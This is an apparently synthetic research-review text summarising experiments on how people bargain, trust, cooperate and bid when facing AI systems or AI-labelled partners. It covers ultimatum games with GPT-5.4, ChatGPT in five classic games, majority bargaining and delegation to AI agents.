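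The students' offers to GPT-5.4 fell by almost a point per round, from roughly 42 in the first round to 34 in the last. Offers between humans fell at about the same rate, so much of the learning was probably about the advantage of moving first. The students may also have learned something about GPT-5.4, since those who faced it were somewhat more likely to say they had probed for the lowest amount their opponent would accept.

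### Refusing 40 points

GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points when it moved first. No responder could earn more by refusing, because even if the AI had accepted a counteroffer of zero, the responder's 100 points would have been worth only 40 at stage two. The students who faced GPT-5.4 without a beneficiary still refused 18 of its 130 opening offers. Their counteroffers averaged 19 points, which would have earned them about 32 if accepted.

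A wrong belief about how GPT-5.4 would react within the round can't explain these refusals, because no reaction would have left the responder better off. Some students may have hoped for a better offer in a later round. That would have been a misjudgement, since GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds and the students had not seen its prompt. Refusals became rare in the later rounds, which could equally well mean that students found out the offer stayed at 40 or that they stopped minding it.

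Over all ten rounds, people accepted offers below 50 about equally often from humans and from GPT-5.4, but in the last five rounds they were significantly less likely to accept such offers from a human, as the older research would predict. Students who had bargained with the AI also reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer of them said they had punished unfair offers, which seems to reflect a difference in attitude. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.4's offers hardly varied, while the low offers from humans varied widely and averaged about 39.

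Letting a human benefit from the AI's points made a much clearer difference. Under this rule, a student had a 50% chance of being paid for their own points and a 50% chance of being paid for the points that an AI in the same role had earned against another participant. Refusing an offer from GPT-5.4 could therefore cost another participant money. Students refused only three of GPT-5.4's 126 offers below 50.

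The rule also made refusals cheaper for the students themselves, because their own points counted only half the time. Purely selfish players would have had less reason to accept, yet acceptance rose from 86% to 98%. That makes concern for the other participant a convincing explanation. (With 26 students in each group, the evidence is less overwhelming than it looks. A test that treats every choice as independent gives *p* < 0.001, but one that allows for repeated choices by the same student gives only *p* < 0.05.)

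People accepted low offers more often from an AI, GPT-5.4, that was earning money for a human than from a human proposer. One possible reason is that refusing the AI's offer would take money from someone who wasn't to blame for it, while refusing a human's offer would take money from the person who made it.

Fu and colleagues see their result as similar to that of Ozkes and colleagues, but the beneficiary affected people's earnings differently. It made people more willing to give up money in the earlier experiment, whereas it stopped them from making costly refusals in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where second movers' average payoff rose from 36.7 points to 40.2.

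### Were the lower offers a matter of belief?

The students overestimated GPT-5.4's opening offers, predicting about the same offers from it as from human proposers. This resembles the anthropomorphic projection that He and colleagues found.

The error seems to have done the students no harm, since those who overestimated GPT-5.4's generosity by more did not make noticeably different offers or refuse more often. By contrast, students who expected human proposers to offer 10 points more tended to offer about 2 points more themselves and were less willing to accept low offers. Their idea of what people normally offer seems to have guided them even when they were bargaining with a machine.

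The students also expected bargaining to take longer than it did, especially with the AI. Those who overestimated its length the most were less willing to accept low offers, and the same link appeared when Fu and colleagues included the games between humans. The link doesn't show that the expectation caused the refusals, but a player who expects a long negotiation may refuse the first offer automatically, which could cost them money.

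Buyers might also overpay because they trust an algorithm's offer too much. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers imagined haggling over a price. Their counteroffers stayed closer to an algorithm's offer than to a person's because they thought the algorithm's offer was more accurate and better informed. That trust is misplaced if the seller has programmed the algorithm to start high.

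Fu and colleagues did not ask the students how low an offer they thought GPT-5.4 would accept, which is the belief that matters most to a proposer. The students may therefore have offered it less because they thought it would settle for less, or because they didn't care what a program earned. Fu and colleagues favor the second explanation, and *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2025) gives it some support. When participants in that study were ahead of a human partner, they would give up about 53p to raise the partner's payoff by £1. When they were behind, they would give up about 6p to lower the partner's payoff by £1, and about the same to lower a machine's. Fu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people care less about a machine's payoff unless a human benefits from it.

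Proposers usually end up ahead and responders behind, so these attitudes would explain why people made lower offers to GPT-5.4 but refused its offers about as often as they refused a human's. They would also lead people to offer more when another participant could receive GPT-5.4's earnings, but the average offer was almost the same, at 38.3 with the beneficiary and 38.2 without.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a mild concern for someone else was not enough to stop proposers from exploiting the advantage of moving first. But proposers had less reason than usual to be greedy, because their own points counted only half the time. The students may also not have thought much about the beneficiary. Nearly all of them understood the rule, but 15 of the 26 said it had little effect on their decisions. Or they may have made lower offers because they expected GPT-5.4 to accept them, in which case a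 beneficiary would change little. They would have been largely right, since GPT-5.4 accepted 38 points almost every time.

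## Trust, cooperation and coordination with an AI partner

Bargainers split a fixed sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Players who trust each other or coordinate can both gain, but often only if each expects the other to do its part. In most experiments, people cooperate less with an AI partner than with a human one. Some misjudge the AI, but many take advantage of an AI they expect to cooperate.

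### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players choose at the same time between hunting stag, which works only if both do it, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and someone who hunts stag alone gets 0. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average, which is more than hunting hare earns only if *p* is above 75%.

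Suppose hunting stag pays 4 if both partners do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. If an AI partner hunts stag 90% of the time but the player expects 50%, the player values stag at only 2 and hunts hare for 3. Stag would have earned 3.6 on average, so the wrong belief loses the player 0.6. The opposite error is worse here. A player who expects 90% from an AI that hunts stag half the time will choose stag and earn 2 on average, 1 less than hare pays.

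When the AI plays on its owner's behalf, the owner loses more from the player's mistake than the player does. An AI that hunts stag 90% of the time earns its owner 3.9 on average when the player also hunts stag, but 0.3 when the player hunts hare.

In a coordination game, unlike a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even a completely selfish player wants to cooperate if their partner will. The right choice depends on predicting what the partner will do, so false beliefs about an AI do the most damage in these games.

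### Five games with ChatGPT deciding for the partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on how people treat a language model as a partner, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. ChatGPT always acted on behalf of a real participant, who received whatever it earned. The researchers had collected its decisions beforehand, using the January 2023 version.

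In the trust game, the sender could keep 2 units or send them to the receiver. If sent, they became 6 units, and the receiver chose how many to return. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and they earned 5 units each if they picked the same one or 2 each if they didn't. The other three games were the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the ultimatum game.

In most versions of the experiment, participants made each decision twice, once with a human partner and once with a partner whose decision ChatGPT would make. The table shows their average decisions and what ChatGPT did in the same position.

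| Decision | Toward a human | Toward ChatGPT | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent the money | 74% | 62% | Often sent it |
| Trust game: units returned out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | Returned little |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game: picked Earth, the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked Earth |
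| Ultimatum game: units offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Offered more than people did |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | Accepted less than people did |

People trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted other humans, and were less trustworthy, cooperative and generous toward it. They also coordinated with it less well. The differences were modest but consistent. Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this experience did not significantly reduce the effect. Participants could answer seven questions about their personality so that ChatGPT would decide more as they would, but this made no difference to how others treated it.

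The design may exaggerate the gap. Asking people to answer separately for a human and an AI suggests that their answers should differ, and some participants may have given different answers for that reason.

### Which of these reactions were mistakes

Dvorak and colleagues describe people's reactions to ChatGPT as lowering payoffs. In an earlier version of their paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), they put the average loss at 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. They calculated this by matching one person's choices toward ChatGPT with another's, so the 6% is what two humans would lose if each believed that ChatGPT was deciding for the other. It is a poor measure of what people lost by misjudging ChatGPT, which depends on what ChatGPT actually chose.

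In the stag hunt, playing safe with ChatGPT was clearly a mistake. Each player earned 8 units if both cooperated, and a player who played safe against a cooperating partner earned 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% who played safe each gave up 3 units. Most of them would probably have done the same with a person, since 24% played safe toward humans. Players who did so lost less, about 1.6 units on average if the human partner cooperated 76% of the time, and a cautious player could defend the choice as avoiding a risk. There was no such risk with ChatGPT, but participants could not have known that.

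In the trust game, senders were right to lower their trust when ChatGPT was involved. A sender needs at least 2 of the 6 units back to avoid a loss. People returned 2.55 on average to a human sender, so trusting a person was slightly profitable on average. ChatGPT returned less than people did, and senders earned less when it was randomly assigned to decide in their partners' place.

The coordination game is the clearest test of beliefs because both players always earn the same, so they want to pick the same planet whatever they think of AI. Most people picked Earth and ChatGPT rarely did, so most people failed to match it. The researchers count the fall in the share picking Earth, from 69% to 60%, as harmful, which it would be between two humans. Against this ChatGPT, switching away from Earth was sensible, because someone who picked one of the other four planets at random would have matched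 it about a quarter of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a ChatGPT that always cooperated earned people 8 units instead of 5, at the expense of the participant for whom ChatGPT was playing. Defecting would be a mistake only for someone who wanted to cooperate with a cooperative partner but wrongly expected ChatGPT to defect.

The researchers couldn't say how many people this describes, because they did not ask participants to predict ChatGPT's choices. Their measure of "belief in the kindness of the other player" averages how often people trusted and cooperated, so someone who cares less about the partner would also score lower. Some more direct evidence comes from a questionnaire, in which participants rated AI at 2.08 for being trustworthy and cooperative, and humans at 2.25, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their stated concern for equality dropped more, from 3.26 with a human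 to 2.99 with an AI.

### When people don't know who is deciding

In another version of the experiment, participants could secretly let ChatGPT make their decisions. Their partners knew this was possible but not whether it had happened, and they played much as they would with a human. For example, 72% sent money in the trust game.

Participants correctly expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. When they could do so secretly, participants handed over 41% of their decisions. Dvorak and colleagues combined all seven decisions into an index, on which higher values mean choices that would help two humans earn more. The index averaged 0.69 toward humans and 0.65 toward ChatGPT. If people had simply averaged their two ways of playing, a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT should have lowered the index to about 0.67, but it was 0.71.

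People seem to treat an AI differently only when they know it is deciding, which complicates the case for disclosure. But much of the difference may instead have come from asking some participants for two answers side by side, since those with an unknown partner gave only one.

Delegation was only slightly less common when the partner would find out, at 38%. People handed over more than half of their decisions about whether to trust, but only about a quarter of their stag hunt decisions. The researchers think people did not want to risk ChatGPT failing to cooperate. If so, people misjudged ChatGPT, which always cooperated. Participants who delegated also did not have to write a reason for their choice, so the overall figures may overstate how much they wanted ChatGPT's judgement.

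People also had trouble detecting ChatGPT from its choices alone. The 647 raters did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time, and worse than chance in the coordination game. When they could also read the written reasons, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs.

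### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used several one-shot games. Each participant played one game with either a human or an AI and predicted the partner's choice. The AI was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so it was correct to expect it to behave like a person.

In their trust game, the sender could end the game with 30 points for each player or pass the decision to the receiver. The receiver then chose between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves and nothing for the sender. The researchers also used the game of Chicken, in which a player does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects.

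| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, receiver | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as much as humans would, with no statistically significant differences in expectation. But they cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma, in chicken and as receivers in the trust game.

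The receivers' choices are the strongest evidence that people were exploiting the AI rather than misjudging it. Receivers chose after the sender had already cooperated, so they didn't have to predict what the sender would do. Three-quarters of receivers shared the money with a human sender, but only a third shared it with the AI. Those who kept it earned 100 points instead of 70, so they lost nothing if they didn't care what the AI received.

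In the simultaneous games, the researchers looked only at participants who expected their partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of them cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. In chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Many participants therefore took advantage of an AI they expected to cooperate.

People might also have wanted to beat a machine, and Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to check this. A player who expected the AI to cooperate could finish ahead of it by playing safe, but would earn 50 points instead of 100. Among participants who expected cooperation, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with a human, so most seem to have cared more about the money than about winning. The researchers attribute the small gap to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

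Nearly half of the senders wrongly predicted that the AI receiver would keep everything, when it shared three times out of four. Almost the same proportion made this mistake about human receivers, so the error was not specific to AI.

Participants had also read that the AI was being developed to weigh outcomes much as people do, which would lead them to expect human-like behavior. Karpus and colleagues later repeated the trust game and chicken with a different introduction, and drew the same conclusion from all nine of their experiments. The original description may still help explain why their senders trusted the AI as much as a person, while Dvorak and colleagues' participants trusted ChatGPT less.

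An expectation that is right for one AI can be badly wrong for another. About half of the participants expected the AI to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and it did so 49% of the time. The same expectation was far too high for GPT-4o in He and colleagues' study and would have been far too low for ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment.

### Less exploitation in Japan

Whether people exploit a cooperative AI may depend partly on their culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. Among Japanese receivers in the trust game, 66% shared with a human and 56% with the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with both at nearly the same rate, just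 over 40%.

The researchers describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't establish this. Across both games, 69% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with the AI, a difference that could be real or due to chance. The data better support the finding that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States.

Feelings such as guilt may explain the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Expectations can't explain the difference, because the Japanese participants expected slightly less cooperation from the AI than the Americans did. The difference in guilt could still come from a belief, but it would be about something like whether a machine can be hurt, not about how the machine plays.

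### Trust and generosity across many experiments

A meta-analysis of older research shows a similar split. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans. The agents, which included robots, virtual characters and chatbots, had to perform as well as the human partners. The analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies and covered 23 kinds of response.

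Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average response to an agent − average response to a human) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for sample size. A negative number means a weaker response to agents. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior, such as sharing money | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
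| Trust shown in behavior | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust as people report it | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |

People were clearly less generous to agents than to humans, but their behavior showed about as much trust in agents as in humans. If generosity follows a bell curve, a *g* of −0.648 means that the average person facing an agent is less generous than about 74% of people facing a human. The same calculation for behavioral trust gives about 51%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

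A player can think an AI perfectly reliable and still see no reason to share money with it, because trusting and sharing depend on different things. Trusting means taking a risk in the hope of gaining from it, so it depends mainly on what the player expects the partner to do. Sharing benefits only the partner, so it depends on how much the player cares about the partner. *Algorithm exploitation* shows this pattern within one experiment, a trust game. Senders' trust was about 0.1 higher with the AI than with humans, while receivers' willingness to share was about 0.9 lower, measured in the same units.

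Equal trust was also reasonable in these studies, because the agents performed as well as the humans. But the results for behavioral trust varied considerably between studies, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 61% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The result for prosocial behavior is more consistent but comes from only nine studies.

The meta-analysis included no studies of generative AI, so it doesn't show how much people trust language models. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted humans, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This difference is small, but larger than the meta-analysis would suggest.

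### Do language models repay trust?

In a trust game, the amount sent is tripled, so the sender breaks even if the partner returns a third of the tripled amount. Trusting a language model is therefore wise only if it returns more than that. An earlier meta-analysis of trust games between humans found that people return 37.2% on average, which gives the sender only about $1.12 for each dollar sent. A model that returned 30% would give back 90 cents, and caution would be justified.

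The evidence from early models points both ways. The ChatGPT of January 2023 returned less than people did. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard play trust games against copies of themselves between November 2023 and January 2024. ChatGPT-4 sent and returned more than people did unless the researchers told it to be selfish. Claude and Bard were sometimes above the human level and sometimes below it. (The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment, which is a narrow comparison.)

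Instructions made more difference than the choice of model. When the researchers told the models to play as selfish people, all three sent and returned less money than humans did. People dealing with an AI delegate usually can't see its owner's instructions, so someone who trusts ChatGPT because it has always been helpful to them may be dealing with a copy that was told to keep the money.

For newer models, the best evidence is indirect. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models what share of the money they expected a receiver to return. To find each model's default expectation, the researchers showed it five past exchanges, asked for a prediction, and used that prediction to generate five new exchanges. They repeated this 30 times.

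The method works because each prediction combines what the model was just shown with its default prediction. Suppose a model's default is 37%, it gives the two equal weight, and it starts with exchanges in which receivers returned 90%. Leaving out random variation, its successive predictions would be about 64%, 50%, 44% and 40%, and would keep moving toward 37% as the effect of the starting point quickly faded.

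GPT-4.1's default expectations were closest to how people behave. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, two of the newer models, expected less than the human average of 37.2%. That might be a reason to trust them less if models that expect little from others also return little themselves. Yan and colleagues checked this connection only for GPT-4.1, whose expectations predicted its own returns with a correlation of 0.82. A calculation that used no particular expectation did almost as well, at 0.79, so this is only weak evidence that the expectations are a guide to behavior.

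Training can also change how a model treats its partners. *Social Priors* (2026) tested models trained to be either prosocial or antisocial by having them decide how much of $10 to send in a trust game. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned plenty, the prosocial models sent about $8.60, whether the other player was simply a person or was described as using an AI assistant. The antisocial models sent $7.30 to the person but only $3.70 to the AI user. These figures measure how much the models trust others, and a model that trusts readily is not necessarily trustworthy. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, for example, often sent money but rarely returned much.

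A trust game also tests very little of what people rely on a model for. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* notes that it reduces trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. A model that repays trust may still coordinate poorly. Ou and colleagues cite *Playing repeated games with large language models* as finding that language models do well in games that reward self-interest but worse in games that require coordination. The ChatGPT model that always cooperated in the stag hunt but rarely picked Earth fits that description.

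## Group bargaining, and being represented by an AI

When two people bargain, neither can get a deal without the other, but in a group of three that decides by majority, two players can agree and leave the third with nothing. A player the others think is an AI could therefore lose money by being left out of deals or by getting less from them. Godazgar and colleagues measured both in an experiment where every player was human.

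### A majority game with AI labels

Three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Each proposed a division by choosing a cell on a shared grid, and could move to another cell at any time. Once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the division was final, and anyone who hadn't joined got nothing. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of the round and its value fell steadily to zero by the end, so delay reduced what everyone could earn.

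Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus. Players saw the other two members of their group labeled as human or AI, but never saw their own label. About half of the groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human gameplay, while the rest read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent.

### Worse terms and fewer deals

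In groups with both labels, human-labelled players earned an average of £0.879 per round and AI-labelled players earned £0.725. Opening offers to AI-labelled opponents were already 0.73 points lower than those to human-labelled ones. Players who were themselves labelled as AI, without knowing it, also offered less to AI-labelled opponents.

When human-labelled players faced two human-labelled opponents, they first offered each of them about 3.0 points on average. When one opponent had the AI label, they offered that opponent 2.4 and the other one 3.3. So they seem to have taken about 0.6 points from the AI-labelled player's share, kept half and offered the other half to the human-labelled opponent.

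AI-labelled players took part in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. When they did take part, they earned £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. A player's average earnings are the chance of being in the deal multiplied by the average payoff from it:

- human label: 0.882 × £0.996 = £0.878
- AI label: 0.835 × £0.873 = £0.729

The gap is about £0.150. (It differs slightly from the gap between the averages above because each round counts equally here, rather than each participant.) To divide it into two parts, Godazgar and colleagues changed one factor at a time and held the other at its average for the two labels:

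- exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × £0.935 = £0.044, or 29% of the gap
- worse terms: (£0.996 − £0.873) × 0.859 = £0.106, or 71% of the gap

In earlier experiments with the same bargaining structure, Baranski and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of deals. In this study, other players usually included AI-labelled players in deals but paid them less.

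The two parts of the gap are hard to separate completely, because a player who insists on better terms is easier to leave out. Some AI-labelled players may have stayed in deals only because they accepted less. If they had held out for as much as human-labelled players got, exclusion might have accounted for more of the gap.

Deals were unequal even when all three players joined, which happened in 58% of the agreements that the researchers could fully reconstruct. In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned about 12p less from these three-player deals. The last player to join usually got the smallest share, but AI-labelled players were not noticeably more likely to join last.

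### Was it a mistake to offer them less?

The low offers don't seem to have backfired on the people who made them. The three players' average earnings add up to about £2.42 per round in all-human groups, £2.42 in groups with one AI label and £2.39 in groups with two, so the label mostly moved money between players. Human-labelled players earned about £0.88 in mixed groups, compared with £0.81 when everyone had the human label.

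Players did not clearly gain by making deals with AI-labelled partners. When they faced one opponent of each kind and reached a two-player deal, they kept 5.37 points with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human-labelled players made 63% of these deals with the human-labelled opponent. The data can't show whether that preference lost them points, because nobody knows what the other opponent would have agreed to.

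Players bargained with the same partners for ten rounds, so they had a chance to notice that the supposed AI bargained like anyone else. The gap did not clearly shrink, but the estimate is imprecise. It is consistent with anything from a fall of about 11p between the first round and the last to a rise of about 4p. Low offers may also have reinforced the beliefs that led to them. If both opponents make poor offers to the player they think is an AI, that player has no better deal available and good reason to accept, so the opponents see an "AI" that settles for less.

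Describing the AI as a person's delegate made little difference. The gap was 16.0p for AI agents and 14.8p for delegates, though the experiment could not quite rule out a small effect. This fits the results of two-player bargaining with GPT-5.4, where people refused fewer low offers when a human would benefit but did not offer more themselves.

Labels may matter less when players can't single anyone out. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, concluded that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how the group behaves, not on who is an AI. Their players received only anonymous feedback about the whole group, whereas the bargainers could choose how much to offer each opponent.

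The bargaining experiment measures the effect of the AI label, not how well people judge real AI bargainers. The instructions described the AI as trained on human gameplay, which gave players some reason to expect it to bargain like a human. Players who expected this may have offered less because they thought an AI deserved less, not because they expected it to accept less.

### Do people think an AI deserves less?

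The norm study by Niszczota and Antoniou offers some indirect evidence. In its second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

People rated an AI delegate's refusals of the lowest offers as less appropriate than a person's by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. So people seem to accept that a model can turn down a bad offer on someone's behalf. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI-labelled players got less because others thought they deserved less, since people who thought so should also have found the AI's refusals less appropriate. However, people may approve of a refusal without making fair offers themselves.

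People do judge the same split differently when a model makes it on someone's behalf. In the earlier British experiment, where the recipient couldn't refuse, eight of the eleven splits of £10 got lower ratings when a model made them. These were the splits that gave the recipient £7 or less.

The even split lost 0.20 points, almost as much as the largest drop, 0.21 points for giving £4. An even split is hard to call unfair, so people were probably objecting in part to letting a model decide at all. If so, people who delegate can't avoid disapproval just by having their model make fair offers.

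In the ultimatum game, people found it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but they did find it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model give away too much of its owner's money. But in the 21-round experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people were less likely to refuse such generous offers from an AI than from a human. People's judgments about which refusals are acceptable therefore don't reliably predict how they will respond to an AI's offer.

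### How people and models trade in groups

Whether offering an AI less is a mistake depends on how real AI systems bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and a specially written program in a three-player trading game.

Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had their own private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for every other color. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain if the first sells blue chips to the second for green ones. Players took turns proposing a trade, nine times in all, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade.

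The program was a Bayesian agent. It started with every set of values its opponents might have, proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and ruled out any values that didn't fit their responses. It assumed that opponents would accept any trade that left them better off.

The table shows results with three colors of chip. The first column compares each group's total gains with the most it could have earned if everyone's values had been known.

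| Group | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain per completed trade | Chips given per chip received (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

People and GPT-4o earned about the same in total but traded very differently. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth. GPT-4o typically offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

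Someone who expected GPT-4o to trade like a person might therefore ask for too little. Suppose a player values red chips at $0.80. Swapping five green chips for five red ones gains them $1.50. At GPT-4o's typical rate, five green chips would buy eight red ones, for a gain of $3.90, so the player would miss out on $2.40 by making the even swap.

This assumes that GPT-4o would accept a trade on the terms it tends to propose, which the experiment did not test. People played only with people, and each kind of AI played only with its own kind. This separation probably helped the Bayesian agents, because their opponents accepted any profitable trade, as the agents assumed. People sometimes turned down profitable trades, so the agents would have misjudged them.

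The two language models date from 2024, and their generosity was not typical of the other models Qian and colleagues tried. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, proposed trading one chip for one chip in about 90% of their offers.

### Choosing an adviser, a coach or a delegate

People can also misjudge an AI that represents them, by relying on it too much or too little. Anthropic has already tried this kind of representation in *Project Deal*, a marketplace it set up in which its model Claude bought, sold and negotiated for the company's San Francisco employees.

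Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the same chip game to see how much control people would give up. Their 243 participants played three games in groups of three, each with a different kind of help:

- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on the move the player was planning.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

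Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds of help, with a prompt that had helped it earn more than people did in simulated games. Participants didn't know about this advantage. On each turn, they could use the AI or play for themselves, and nobody could see whether the others were using it. Afterwards, they said which kind of help they would want if they played again.

| Help available | Participants who preferred it | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
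|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 percentage points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 percentage points |

(The other 21% wanted no AI help.)

On these averages, most people did not choose the kind of help that earned the most. Zhu and colleagues present this as a mismatch between preference and performance, but the evidence is weak. The delegate's effect is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The tests also compare each kind of help with groups that played without AI in the earlier study by Qian and colleagues. To show that people chose badly, Zhu and colleagues would need to compare the delegate directly with the adviser.

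The score used for the earlier human groups is also lower than their published average. Zhu and colleagues report that the 72 groups achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, but Qian and colleagues reported 60%, 59% and 54% for games with two, three and four colors, which average about 58%. Only the four-color games, which 24 of the groups played, match the lower figure. Unless the two papers calculated the share differently, either the comparison uses fewer than 72 groups or the delegate's advantage is about half as large as reported.

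It is also unclear whether individual players who wanted to keep control gave up money by not delegating. Players with access to a delegate earned about 16% more on average than those without, though this too could be due to chance. But among players with access, those who never used the delegate to make an offer earned slightly more than those who did. They may have been better players, or benefited from the offers that other people's delegates made.

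Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people couldn't make the AI's proposals worse. Some evidence supports this. Participants changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But completed trades that began with the adviser's help were about as numerous as those proposed by the delegate and created almost as much value. Most of the difference came from offers that people made without AI help, which were better in the delegate games, and people's changes to the AI's suggestions can't directly explain that.

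Some people may have used the AI less because they had wrong beliefs about it. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand used it more, and they could not tell from the instructions how well it played. Anyone who avoided it because of wrong beliefs would have made the opposite mistake from the users in He and colleagues' model, whose projection leads them to delegate too readily. But many participants who preferred the adviser said they valued keeping control. That preference is a mistake only if they would have given up control had they known what they were losing by keeping it.

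In a real negotiation, the other side may know that a delegate is involved. The 18% gap in earnings between the two labels in the majority game is roughly as large as the 16% that individuals gained from access to a hidden delegate, although the two games are too different to say that one would cancel out the other. Participants who saw AI labels in the majority game were fairly open to having an AI negotiate for them, with an average willingness of 4.1 out of 6. They could not have known how much the label could reduce their earnings, because none of them had seen their own label.

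## Bidding and trading against algorithms

A bargainer who misjudges an AI counterpart often gets a second chance, because a refusal can lead to a counteroffer. In a first-price auction, a bidder who misjudges a rival AI can't revise their single sealed bid.

### When a wrong belief about a bidder costs money

Suppose a bidder values an object at 80 and has one rival, an AI whose bid they think is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. A bid of *b*, up to 50, wins with probability *b*/50 and leaves a profit of 80 − *b*, so on average it earns

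(*b*/50) · (80 − *b*).

The best bid is 40, which wins four times in five and earns 32 on average. The table shows how that bid does if the AI bids differently than assumed (ignoring ties).

| What the AI really bids | Best bid | Average profit from the best bid | Average profit from bidding 40 | Payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Anything from 0 to 50 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
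| Anything from 0 to 100 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Always 45 | Just above 45 | Almost 35 | 0 | Almost 35 |

If the AI bids up to 100, the bidder has underestimated its range by half, but the mistake costs them nothing on average because 40 is still their best bid. It wins half as often as they expected, but so does every lower bid. A higher bid would win more often, but not by enough to make up for the higher price.

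If the AI never bids above 30, a bidder who offers 40 pays 10 more than necessary, because 30 would always win. The opposite error costs less. A bidder who expects the AI to stop at 30, when it goes up to 50, bids 30 and earns 30 on average instead of 32. The largest loss in the table comes from failing to see that the AI is predictable. Against an AI that always bids 45, a bidder who offers 40 never wins, but would always win by offering slightly more than 45.

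### Programs that replay human bids

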